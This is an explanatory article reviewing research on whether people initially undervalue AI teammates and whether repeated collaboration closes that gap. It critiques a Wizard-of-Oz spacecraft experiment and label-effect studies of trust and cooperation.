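# Initial bias against AI teammates and what repeated collaboration changes

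## What would count as a bias against an AI teammate?

A human-AI team is one or more people and at least one AI system that do interdependent work towards a shared goal. The members need each other's contributions, so one member's mistake or delay becomes a problem for the rest. Researchers have studied such teams in games, aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that researchers examined performance most often and trust next.

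An example from office work is Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. It adds Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to the workplace chat program Slack, where anyone in a channel can give it a task by typing its name. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), it remembers relevant information from its channels and can plan tasks for later. Quartz (2026) described it as monitoring channels and acting on its own. According to Todorova's *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (2026), it can also follow a conversation and join in when its instructions and memory suggest that it should. One of its jobs at Anthropic is compiling weekly issue reports. If such a report leaves out a serious fault, people who rely on it to plan their week will plan badly.

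An AI teammate has its own role in the team and acts without waiting for a request each time. The same model in a private chat window would be a tool, because someone asks it a question, reads the answer and decides whether to use it. Both use language fluently, so fluency does not distinguish them. *Out of sync* (2026) describes the new kind of team member as an agent that takes initiative, adopts a role and persists across the group's work. Claude Tag is closer to a tool when somebody tags it for a quick answer and closer to a teammate when it speaks up unprompted.

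Some published experiments also fail to distinguish AI teammates clearly from tools. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) treats interdependence as what separates teaming from tool use, and finds some experimental "teams" in which it is hard to say how the AI was more than a simple tool. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, make the same criticism of many AI "team members" in the literature. Researchers still dispute whether an AI can be a teammate, and *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points out that calling it one does not establish that the team will perform well. The user of a tool can ignore a bad answer with little consequence, whereas a colleague of an AI teammate has to work around whatever it does, so findings about how people treat AI advice may apply only partly to teams.

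Participants in Qin, Lee and Sajda's *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) flew a simulated spacecraft and rated an AI crew member below a human in the same role after one session, but about level with the human after three. Calling such a result a prejudice that wore off would require evidence that the low initial rating reflected prejudice, and separate evidence that the prejudice faded.

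### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on a partner, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Much of the field starts from Lee and See's definition, as restated in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), that trust is the attitude that an agent will help achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is what a person does, such as choosing the partner, following its advice or leaving it a task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

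Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a partner and how well that partner performs. Someone who expects four correct answers in ten from a partner that gives four is as well calibrated as someone who expects nine from a partner that gives nine. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses that a single overall trust score cannot reveal calibration, because it doesn't measure the partner's performance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers vary how trustworthy the AI is and check whether people's reliance changes with it. A person who follows the AI's advice 80% of the time, whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time, fails that test.

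Raees and Papangelis use a more demanding standard, known in the literature as appropriate reliance. The person has to accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. If an AI gets eight of ten decisions right and its user accepts all ten, the user also gets eight right but has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad.

Trust and reliance can differ, and sometimes people rely less on those they trust more. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, who said they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They expected mistakes from AI but used it anyway, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. Eight interviews can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is.

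Large surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, show something similar. In 2025 the share of respondents who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29%, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) opened with the same contrast. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% used AI for at least an hour a day, but only 7% trusted it for important work decisions.

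The 2026 survey also reported that the share with some level of trust had risen from 31% to 87%, but the answer options had changed. In 2025 respondents said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. In 2026 they could choose conditional answers, and 48% said they trusted the output when they could easily verify it. The change in options presumably explains some of the increase. Any claim about bias against AI teammates also has to specify the measure, because a gap in ratings may close while people go on choosing human partners, or the reverse.

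### Telling a bias from a fair verdict

People show an initial bias against an AI teammate when, early on, they rate it lower, choose it less often or give it a smaller share than its behaviour warrants. This is hard to establish because AI teammates may well deserve low ratings. A 2024 review by Schmutz and colleagues concluded that human-AI teams generally coordinated and communicated worse than all-human ones. Someone who gives two points out of seven to a partner that ignores requests and acts at the wrong moment is rating it accurately. To find a bias, researchers need some standard for the rating that the behaviour deserved.

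The simplest test compares an AI teammate with a human in the same role. One group works with the AI, another with the human, and each group rates its teammate. The results show an employer what to expect when an AI system replaces a colleague. They don't show why the ratings differ, because the teammates differ in how they behave as well as in whether they are called AI or human. Even a fair judge would rate the human higher if the human were more skilled.

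Researchers can keep a partner's behaviour the same and change only what they tell participants about the partner. The resulting difference in how participants treat the partner is the label effect. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a fuller design that crosses the partner's actual identity with its reported one. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had participants play a repeated game with either a human or a bot, and told them either truthfully or falsely which it was.

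Crossing the partner's actual identity with the label it is given can separate the effect of an AI's behaviour from the effect of the label. In a hypothetical study using a seven-point scale, a human introduced as a human scores 5.5 and an AI introduced as an AI scores 4.0, a gap of 1.5. The same AI, introduced to other participants as a human, scores 4.9. The AI's behaviour then accounts for 0.6 of the gap (5.5 minus 4.9) and the label for the remaining 0.9 (4.9 minus 4.0). The fourth combination, a human introduced as an AI, tests whether this split holds. It does if that person scores 4.6, because the label again lowers the score by 0.9. If that person scores 5.4, the label lowers scores mainly when the partner also behaves like a machine, and the gap can't be divided cleanly between behaviour and label.

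Even a clean label effect may come from a penalty for "AI" or a bonus for "human". A condition with no label, such as the blind phase that Pal and colleagues used with written explanations, helps to tell them apart. The label also gives people information. Someone who has watched several AI agents do similar work badly has some reason to expect less of the next one. That expectation can be right on average and wrong about this partner, and it becomes harder to defend after an hour of watching the partner work. In live teamwork, people may also speak less to a partner they believe to be an AI, and a responsive partner who hears less will do worse. The partners' behaviour then differs, although only their labels differed at the start.

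The remaining comparison is between a person's belief about the partner and the partner's actual record, so it needs no second partner. Researchers ask how many of the next ten tasks the AI will get right, then count how many it does. If people say five and the AI gets eight, they have underrated it. This doesn't show a bias against AI in particular, because the same people might expect four from a human who gets seven. The count is also noisy, since a partner with a true success rate of 80% will get six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight. And the method works only for tasks that can be scored as right or wrong, which rules out qualities such as leadership.

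### Mistaken beliefs and preferences for people

A label effect could come from a mistaken belief that the AI performs worse than it does, or from a preference for human partners regardless of how well they perform. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports signs of both from earlier research by Jussupow and colleagues, in which people held preconceptions about what a system can do and favoured human involvement even without evidence that it improves outcomes.

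A small model shows how the two look alike at first. Let *p* be the success rate a person expects from each partner, and let *h* be the number of percentage points the person would give up to work with a human. The person picks the AI only when

*p*(AI) > *p*(human) + *h*.

Suppose the AI succeeds 80% of the time and the human 70%. Ana and Ben are both right about the human, but they start out believing that the AI succeeds 60% of the time. Ana cares only about results, so her *h* is 0. Ben's *h* is 15. On the first day, both choose the human. After enough shared work, both learn the AI's true rate. Ana switches to the AI because 80 is more than 70. Ben still chooses the human because 80 is less than 70 + 15, even though he is now right about the AI.

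Experience should therefore correct a mistaken belief more readily than a preference. Every task the AI completes is evidence about its success rate, so Ana eventually has to revise her estimate if she keeps seeing the results. No run of successes would prove Ben wrong, because he could have known the true rate from the start and made the same choice. To separate the cases, researchers can ask people to estimate each partner's performance, ideally paying them for accuracy, and then let them choose a partner. If someone estimates accurately and still chooses the weaker human partner, that points to a preference.

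This difference between beliefs and preferences is a matter of degree. A belief will stay wrong if the person never learns how the tasks turned out, and a preference can change as the person spends time with a teammate. Switching to the AI also doesn't prove that a preference has gone. If *h* had been 5, Ben would have switched when Ana did and still had his preference for people.

It is less clear whether Ben is biased. By the definition above he is, because he chooses the AI less often than its behaviour warrants. But he may care about something the success rate doesn't measure. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, observe that an AI, unlike a human teammate, cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions, and it is not an error to want a partner who can answer for a mistake. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate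 while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return, and a better track record would not make them feel more obliged.

Some apparent preferences for human teammates may be preferences about how a teammate behaves. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) concluded that people favour AI partners that let them contribute meaningfully and tend to defer to them. A domineering human might be just as unpopular as a domineering AI, and an AI that learned to let others contribute could win over people who had seemed to object to AI itself.

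### What it takes for a gap to fade

The gap at any session is the average rating of human partners minus the average rating of AI partners. The gap fades if it gets smaller from one session to a later one. A rise in the AI's own rating is not enough to show this, because human partners' ratings may rise just as fast while everyone gets better at the task.

A gap that is statistically significant in the first session but not in the last has not necessarily shrunk, though many readers and researchers conclude that it has. The invented ratings below, on a seven-point scale, show why. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically differ from the true value by chance. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

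| Session | Human partner | AI partner | Gap | Standard error of the gap | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 |

The gap is significant in session 1 and not in session 3, but whether it faded depends on the change between them, which is 1.0 minus 0.6, or 0.4. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of this change would be √(0.4² + 0.4²), about 0.57. The same people usually give the ratings each time, so the estimates are positively correlated and the standard error is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.4, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.32 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The data are therefore consistent with a gap that widened somewhat as well as one that vanished.

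The proper test is a group-by-time interaction, which shows whether the difference between groups depends on the occasion. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* describes a case where two groups differ significantly on an immediate test (*p* = 0.037) but not on a delayed one (*p* = 0.116), although a plot of the scores shows no sign that the gap changed. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives a similar example with effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, yet the two effects don't differ significantly from each other. Researchers often skip the interaction test. When those in the biological sciences asked whether a treatment affected the sexes differently, they used it only 29% of the time, according to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological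 sciences*.

The results in the invented table are too imprecise, as results from small experiments often are, to show whether the gap changed or stayed the same. The *p*-value of 0.13 does not show that the gap had closed by session 3, when the best estimate was still 0.6. Showing that it had closed would require an interval narrow enough to rule out any gap large enough to matter.

Researchers would still have to rule out two other explanations for a significant interaction. The first is a ceiling on ratings. If human partners start at 6.8 out of 7, their ratings have almost no room to rise, so any general improvement in mood will bring the AI's ratings closer to theirs. The second is that the AI may have improved. An agent that stores what it learns about a team, as Claude Tag does, could earn a higher rating in its third week by doing better work, and then the early rating may have been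 fair when people gave it.

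## What did the experiment that reported a fading bias find?

Qin and colleagues, the biomedical engineers at Columbia University who ran the spacecraft experiment, concluded from the narrowing gap in ratings that longer interaction could "mitigate initial biases against AI agents". But the crews with the AI flew worse than the all-human crews, and still did at the end.

### The task

The task was inspired by Apollo 13, whose three astronauts had to work different controls together to bring a damaged spacecraft home. Three crew members fly one craft through a line of 15 red rings towards Earth. The YawPilot steers left and right, the PitchPilot steers up and down, and the ThrustPilot controls the speed. Each looks through a different window and sees only part of the way ahead. Random turbulence keeps knocking the craft off course, so the two steering pilots must correct it often.

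A trial ends as soon as the craft hits a ring, misses one or runs out of time. The rings also shrink, from 2.5 times the craft's radius for the first five to 1.5 times for the last five. *Physiologically informed predictability of a teammate's future actions forecasts team performance* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the timing of the same task with all-human crews. Each trial lasted at most 55 seconds, and a craft at its default speed needed at least 60 to reach Earth, so the ThrustPilot had to speed up for the crew to finish. The ThrustPilot therefore controls how much time the other two have to line the craft up with each ring.

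A crew's score is the number of rings it passes. With 45 trials in each of three sessions, the maximum is 2,025. Because one error ends a trial, small differences in skill produce large differences in score. A crew with a 95% chance of passing each ring will average about 10.2 rings per trial, and a crew with a 90% chance will average about 7.1.

The sessions were at least 24 hours apart, and the participants sat in separate soundproofed rooms. Every five trials, new instructions required them to stay silent, limited them to command words such as "up" and "slower", or let them speak freely. They saw "Success" or "Failure" after each trial and filled in a questionnaire after each session. The analysis included ten crews of three participants and twelve crews of two participants plus Alice, who always flew as ThrustPilot.

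### Alice, a person presented as an AI

An instructional video introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art AI agent that could talk and collaborate in real time. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. The same experimenter played Alice for every crew.

This is the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine while participants believe they are dealing with a real one. It is named after the story's wizard, who turns out to be an ordinary man working machinery behind a curtain. Researchers can use it to study how people would react to an AI that nobody has built yet, and to avoid the faults of a half-working prototype, which might otherwise dominate the results.

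The drawback is that Alice made few mistakes, and those were the kind a person makes. The experiment can show how people treat a capable partner they believe to be an AI, but not how they cope with an AI that misunderstands them or fails in ways no human would. The method also depends on participants believing that Alice was an AI, and Qin and colleagues don't report asking them whether they did. Researchers can now sometimes use a real AI instead of a hidden person. Northwestern's SONIC lab, for example, has described a project in which a teammate run by a language model works with people in a group chat.

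### What the participants thought of Alice

The questionnaire asked participants how helpful each teammate had been and how much each had acted as a leader. The three possible answers were "Not at all", "A little" and "Very well". The researchers compared the ratings of Alice with those of the human ThrustPilots, using one value per crew.

After session 1 Alice scored lower on helpfulness (F(1,20) = 4.948, P = 0.038) and on leadership (F(1,20) = 8.510, P = 0.009). A larger F means a larger difference between the two kinds of crew relative to the variation among crews of the same kind. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, and the 20 is the 22 crews minus the two groups. By session 3 neither difference was significant, and Qin and colleagues called them negligible.

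Participants with Alice in their crew also rated their trust in the AI, which rose over the three sessions (F(2,22) = 10.405, P = 0.0007), both from session 1 to session 2 (P = 0.010) and from session 2 to session 3 (P = 0.005). This is the firmest finding about attitudes because the researchers directly tested the change within the same crews.

The table converts the published F values into gaps measured in standard deviations, which are easier to compare. For two groups of 10 and 12 crews, the gap is √F × √(1/10 + 1/12), where the standard deviation measures how much crews of the same kind differ from one another. All the results favour the human crews.

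| Measure | Session | F(1,20) | P | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the ThrustPilot | 1 | 4.948 | 0.038 | 0.95 |
| Leadership of the ThrustPilot | 1 | 8.510 | 0.009 | 1.25 |
| Rings passed by the crew | 1 | 2.723 | 0.115 | 0.71 |
| Rings passed by the crew | 2 | 11.263 | 0.003 | 1.44 |
| Rings passed by the crew | 3 | 14.349 | 0.001 | 1.62 |

Qin and colleagues give no matching figures for the ratings in sessions 2 and 3, so the size of the remaining gap in ratings is unknown.

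The evidence for the first-session gap in helpfulness is also weaker than its P value of 0.038 suggests. The researchers describe applying a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by making the standard stricter as the number of tests grows. But 0.038 is the uncorrected P value for F(1,20) = 4.948. Multiplying it by three, for the three sessions, gives 0.11, which is not significant. The leadership gap remains significant after the same correction, with a P value of about 0.03, and so do the performance gaps in sessions 2 and 3.

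### Worse flying, more steering and less talk

Over all three sessions, the human crews passed more rings than the crews with Alice (F(1,20) = 23.278, P = 0.0001). The difference was significant in sessions 2 and 3 but not in session 1. Qin and colleagues inferred that human crews gain more from experience. The estimated gap grew from 0.71 to 1.62 standard deviations, but they report no test of that growth. Neither the human crews (P = 0.079) nor the crews with Alice (P = 0.061) improved significantly. The companion experiment, with 17 human crews, found a clear improvement on the same task (P < 0.001), so ten or twelve crews may have been too few to detect learning.

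The researchers also concluded that Alice's presence did more harm as the task got harder. The gap was not significant on the easy rings (P = 0.44) but was on the intermediate rings (P = 0.027) and the hard ones (P = 0.049). This doesn't establish that the gap grew with difficulty, and the F value is smaller for the hard rings than for the intermediate ones. The figures are also difficult to reconcile with the overall result. If a crew's total is the sum of its scores at the three levels, and crews that do well at one level tend to do well at the others, the F value for the total cannot exceed the sum of the three separate F values. That sum is 10.7, but the reported F value for the total is 23.3. The researchers may have calculated the scores for each level in some other way.

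Both steering pilots in crews with Alice also pressed their controls far more often than their counterparts in human crews (P < 0.0001 for each). Crews with Alice spoke less often (P = 0.048) and for less time (P = 0.015). Qin and colleagues interpret the extra steering as an attempt to make up for what the participants saw as Alice's shortcomings, and suggest that it then upset the crew's coordination. This is plausible, but poor coordination could also have caused the extra steering, since a crew that keeps drifting off course has to steer more, whoever controls the speed.

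The bodily measures are harder to interpret. Participants' pupils were wider when they flew with Alice, which the researchers took as a sign of arousal, although the differences in the first two sessions were not significant. Participants also blinked more (P = 0.037), which could mean they were either less engaged or working harder. The reported P values don't support the researchers' statement that blink rates were significantly higher for both steering roles in every session. They are 0.60, 0.42 and 0.48 for the PitchPilot, and 0.77 for the YawPilot in session 1. Brain recordings showed more synchrony between the two participants in one of four frequency bands and no significant difference overall in the other three.

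Qin and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the AI adapted poorly to its teammates and failed to develop a shared understanding of the task with them. But Alice was really an expert human, who would be responsible for any such failures. A more interesting possibility is that participants talked less and steered more simply because they believed they were flying with an AI. The experiment is consistent with that, but it doesn't rule out other differences between Alice and the human ThrustPilots as the cause.

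The researchers point out that Alice pressed the controls about as often as the human ThrustPilots did (P = 0.74), but this doesn't show that Alice flew the same way. Each press counted as one action no matter how long it lasted, so an expert who held the thrust down longer could have flown faster with the same number of presses. Alice also used a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while the human ThrustPilots used a handheld controller and a headset. A faster craft would have made the two novices steer harder and miss more rings, even without any prejudice.

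### Was the first rating too low?

Qin and colleagues say that participants undervalued Alice's contribution at first. They had no independent measure of the rating Alice deserved, so the best argument for their claim is that Alice knew the task well and no participant had done it before. On skill alone, Alice should have scored at least as high as a novice ThrustPilot.

But the questionnaire asked about helpfulness and leadership, which depend on more than skill. Over the whole experiment, human ThrustPilots spoke more often than Alice (P = 0.046). Crew members in separate rooms lead one another mostly by talking, so a teammate who speaks less often may well deserve a lower leadership score. Even if Alice spoke less only because participants spoke less to Alice, the low rating would still have been accurate.

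Participants could also see how their crew was doing, because every trial ended with "Success" or "Failure". Crews with Alice scored an estimated 0.71 standard deviations lower in session 1. The difference was not significant, but it was large enough to make some participants unhappier with their crew. If they blamed the unfamiliar member for the failures, the blame may have been unfair, but it would not have been a prejudice they brought with them.

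The companion experiment reveals another problem with the helpfulness question. Qin and colleagues found that better-performing crews rated one another as less helpful (P < 0.001), and they suggest that high ratings may reflect heavy reliance on teammates for support. Someone who flies well alone needs little help and might report having received little. A low helpfulness score for Alice could therefore reflect several different opinions of how well Alice flies.

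The experiment also can't isolate the label effect, because it had no crews in which participants believed that Alice was a person. A third group flying with the same expert, truthfully introduced as an experienced human pilot, would have helped.

### Did the gap close?

Ten crews of one kind and twelve of the other can detect only very large differences. If σ is the standard deviation among crews, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

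σ × √(1/10 + 1/12) ≈ 0.43σ.

With 20 degrees of freedom, a difference must exceed 2.09 standard errors, or about 0.89σ, to be significant at the 5% level. Psychologists usually call 0.8σ a large effect, so a large gap could miss significance here.

The experiment's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a gap that really exists, was about 20% if the true gap in session 3 was half a standard deviation (0.5σ) and a little over 40% if it was 0.8σ. For 80% power, the true gap had to be about 1.26σ, and the researchers would have needed about 64 crews of each kind if it was 0.5σ. They should therefore have expected a non-significant result in session 3 even if participants still rated Alice noticeably lower.

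The session 1 result for helpfulness was also close to the significance threshold. The estimated gap was 0.95σ, and a drop of only 0.06σ would have made it nonsignificant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05σ to 1.83σ, so the initial gap might have been tiny or very large.

The right test is whether the gap changed between sessions, but Qin and colleagues report no such test for helpfulness or leadership. It would also have had little power. If a crew's ratings in sessions 1 and 3 correlated at 0.5, the change in the gap would have to exceed about 0.89σ to be significant. Even if the 0.95σ helpfulness gap had disappeared completely, the change would barely have been significant. The 1.25σ leadership gap would have had to shrink by more than two thirds.

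A gap in ratings can close because people think better of Alice or because they think less of the human ThrustPilots. Qin and colleagues state that Alice's ratings improved significantly, but the only test over time they report for Alice is for trust.

The companion experiment gives some reason to think that the ratings of humans fell. Across its three sessions, all-human crews passed more rings but rated one another as less and less helpful (F(2,34) = 9.33, P < 0.001). Qin and colleagues suggest that people become more critical as they get to know their teammates. If the human crews in the Alice experiment did the same, the gap would have narrowed even if nobody's opinion of Alice had changed. In an invented example where the three answers count as 0, 1 and 2, human ThrustPilots fall from an average of 1.7 to 1.4 while Alice rises from 1.2 to 1.3. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, and three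 quarters of that change comes from the lower ratings of humans. The companion figures cover all three roles, though, so they don't show whether ratings of human ThrustPilots in particular fell.

The ratings of human ThrustPilots may not have followed one person. In the companion experiment, the researchers reassigned the roles at random before each session. If they did the same in the Alice experiment, the ThrustPilot in session 3 was the same person as in session 1 only about one time in three. Participants with Alice judged the same expert in the same role each time, while those in human crews would often have judged someone who had just taken over the role. Alice's greater practice in the role might then have become more obvious over time and raised Alice's ratings relative to the humans', even if no prejudice faded.

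Trust in Alice did rise, but the researchers did not measure trust in the human ThrustPilots for comparison. People may come to trust almost any teammate over three sessions. So although the rise is good evidence that people warmed to Alice, we can infer little from it about whether they had rated Alice lower for being an AI.

### Separate phases and missing crews

Qin and colleagues ran all the human crews in one phase and recruited new participants for the phase with Alice. Because they did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of crew, any other difference between the phases could have contributed to the differences in ratings and performance. For instance, the participants may have come from a different pool, or the experimenters may have explained the task differently.

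The loss of crews is a more serious concern. The researchers recruited 23 human crews and kept 10, whereas they recruited 13 crews for Alice and kept 12. They lost five human crews and one crew with Alice because somebody missed a session, and eight more human crews because of faults in the computers or the EEG equipment, which records brain activity. A crew of three people has more members who might not return and more equipment that might fail, which could explain the imbalance. But in the remaining human crews, all three people came back twice, and these crews may have got on better or flown better than the ones that dropped out. That would raise both the human ratings and the human scores.

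The faults may also have led the researchers to discard usable data. In the companion experiment, Qin and colleagues left out crews with bad EEG recordings only from the analysis of brain activity, and kept their questionnaires and scores. Doing the same in the Alice experiment might have restored some of the eight crews. If all eight had been restored, the comparison would have been 18 human crews against 12, and the smallest significant gap would have fallen from 0.89σ to about 0.76σ.

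The paper does not appear to have been published in a journal by December 2026, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Qin and Sajda restated the findings on performance, steering, speech, pupils and blinking in *Teaming with AI*, a two-page symposium paper, but left out the ratings. The data and code are public, so other researchers could calculate the average rating of Alice and of the human ThrustPilots in each session and test whether the gap between them changed.

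## Is an AI teammate marked down at first when its work is the same?

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, isolated the effect of the AI label, which the spacecraft experiment could not do. They asked 127 people to imagine working as a marketing expert in a five-person team that was planning an author's book tour. When the team's data analyst moved to another project, participants read the replacement's online portfolio. It described a "data analyst AI agent" for 59 participants and, in the human condition, a "data analyst" for the other 68. The rest of the text was identical.

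Participants rated the AI less trustworthy than the human, 3.75 against 4.02 on a five-point scale (P = 0.011), a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations. They had not seen either newcomer do any work, so only the label or chance can explain the gap.

Georganta and Ulfert also measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence in a colleague's competence and reliability. Affective trust is confidence in a colleague's goodwill, for instance that they will want to listen when you have difficulties. Cognitive trust was almost the same for both labels, but affective trust was 0.44 points lower for the AI. The gap in affective trust may not be a bias, since people could be right to doubt that software wants to listen to them.

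The researchers also tried to measure reliance and found no difference. Participants chose how the team should handle two situations, with options ranging from letting a supervisor hand out the tasks (low trust) to deciding together (high trust). This measure probably didn't capture reliance on the AI at all, because the choices had little to do with the new analyst in particular, and people who trusted the analyst more were no more likely to pick the high-trust options (correlations between −0.07 and −0.12).

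### Working with an "AI" by text chat

In a larger pair of experiments, reported in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), participants did work together. One had 247 two-person teams, each with a designer and a software developer who discussed the features of a fitness app by text. Each held information the other lacked, and they had to share it to choose the right features. The instructions presented the developer as an AI in about half the teams, but another participant always played the part. All developers, whatever their label, first practised a chatbot-like style with rules such as sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions. The other had 106 three-person teams, with a marketing expert as the extra member.

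The table shows how much people trusted the AI or its human counterpart in all three experiments. In teams of two, the ratings were taken at the end of the work. In teams of three, they come from the developer's human colleagues.

| Kind of trust | Setting | AI label | Human label | Gap | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Portfolio only | 4.24 | 4.28 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Cognitive | Team of two | 3.95 | 4.25 | 0.30 | below 0.005 |
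| Cognitive | Team of three | 3.93 | 3.95 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Affective | Portfolio only | 3.58 | 4.02 | 0.44 | below 0.01 |
| Affective | Team of two | 3.40 | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Affective | Team of three | 3.21 | 3.44 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

All six gaps favour the human label, but the significant ones differ between the two groups. Readers of the portfolio doubted the AI's goodwill but not its competence, while people who worked in pairs doubted its competence but not its goodwill. The chatbot style may be one reason, since a "human" who avoids emotions is also hard to warm to. The two scales may also overlap, since the paper's example of a cognitive item, a statement about freely sharing "ideas, feelings, and hopes", sounds more like affective trust.

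Georganta and Ulfert attribute part of the gap in pairs to the AI seeming less trustworthy after the first round, but the evidence for this is thin. The estimated indirect effect is −0.13, and the upper end of its confidence interval is −0.04 in the text but −0.004, just below zero, in a table. The correlation between team type and perceived trustworthiness in that round was also only 0.01.

Participants who played an AI developer also trusted their partner less than those who played a human developer, by 0.25 points in cognitive trust and 0.30 in affective trust. Their partner, the designer, was a human labeled as human in every team, so these lower ratings cannot reflect prejudice against an AI partner. Perhaps the designers were curter with a partner they believed to be an AI, much as crews with Alice talked less, or perhaps playing an AI makes people feel distant from their partner. In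 either case, the label may have changed the conversation as well as how people judged it, and some of the designers' lower ratings could be fair responses to a worse conversation. Georganta and Ulfert saved the chats, so researchers could check whether people wrote differently to an "AI".

The label did not measurably harm the work. Pairs with an "AI" scored 13.82 on the task and human pairs 13.91 (P = 0.56).

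### Does a second human colleague remove the gap?

Georganta and Ulfert found no significant differences in three-person teams, so they suggest introducing AI teammates into teams with at least two people. *You, Me, and the AI* proposes a plausible mechanism, in which employees take cues from how a colleague behaves towards an AI teammate and how much the colleague trusts it. The colleague's trust then raises their own.

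But a significant gap in pairs and a nonsignificant one in threes do not show that team size made the difference. The cognitive gap was 0.28 points smaller in threes than in pairs, a difference with a standard error of about 0.16 and a P value of about 0.08, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The affective gap was larger in threes (0.23) than in pairs (0.11). The experiments also differed in where they recruited people. All participants in the first were recruited at a German university, while many in the second came from a Dutch one. To test the effect of team size, researchers would have to randomly assign people to pairs or threes within one experiment.

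A public goods game gives some independent evidence that labels matter less in groups. In this game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the organisers increase and share out equally. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), labelling one group member as an AI did not predict how much participants cooperated. They rated fairness and trustworthiness about the same under either label. They also saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, and most would not have blamed it for a failure. However, players only learned what the group as a whole had done, so they could not have credited or blamed the AI for its own contribution.

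### Knowing that an AI decides for the other person

The AI label matters more when people face a single partner and stand to lose money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five economic games in pairs. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the winnings. When the AI's involvement was disclosed, the other player made one choice in case the partner decided personally and another in case ChatGPT did.

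Participants treated the AI worse in all five games. In the trust game, one player can entrust money to another, who may send some of it back. Participants trusted a human 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62%. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Participants cooperated 56% of the time with a human and 49% with ChatGPT. An index of how much participants' choices raised the players' earnings was 0.69 with a human and 0.65 with ChatGPT (P < 0.001), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

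Part of this reaction came from a mostly mistaken belief. Participants expected less kindness from ChatGPT, but *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that it usually made generous and cooperative choices. It let its partners down only in the coordination game, where both players win by naming the same item from a list, because it rarely picked the popular answer. In the other games, the mistrust fits the definition of an initial bias.

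The rest of the bias looks more like a preference. In the trust game, recipients sent back less money when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them (2.35 on average, against 2.55 for a human). Fear of what ChatGPT might do cannot explain the smaller return, because it had already acted. A real person received the money either way. Participants also reported caring less about equality when an AI decided for the other player. Watching ChatGPT behave well would correct the mistaken belief but would not necessarily change this preference.

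Everyone in the open conditions saw the human and AI versions side by side, which may have prompted some people to answer them differently. When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, their index was 0.71, about the same as towards a human, although they expected other players to use the AI fairly often. People seem to mistrust the AI only when they know it is deciding. Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the loss, but using it for tasks such as drafting emails teaches people little about how it plays a trust game. This is therefore weak evidence about the effect of experience with a partner.

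### When people trust the AI more

An AI label can also be an advantage. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022), participants were given an AI, human or robot partner for a task that involved either calculation or recognising emotions. Before the calculation task, they trusted the AI more than the human (P < 0.001), with an effect size between small and medium by the usual convention in psychology (r = 0.27). The interaction between task and partner was significant, so the differences in trust between partners depended on the task. After the partner's first correct answer, participants again trusted the AI more than the human, this time across both tasks (r = 0.22).

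That experiment measured trust, but people may also rely more on an AI. In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had people solve chess puzzles and design trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Their teammate was an AI, but the researchers told some participants it was a human. Participants accepted its decisions more often when they believed it was an AI. The pair's performance depended on the teammate's skill, and the label made no significant difference.

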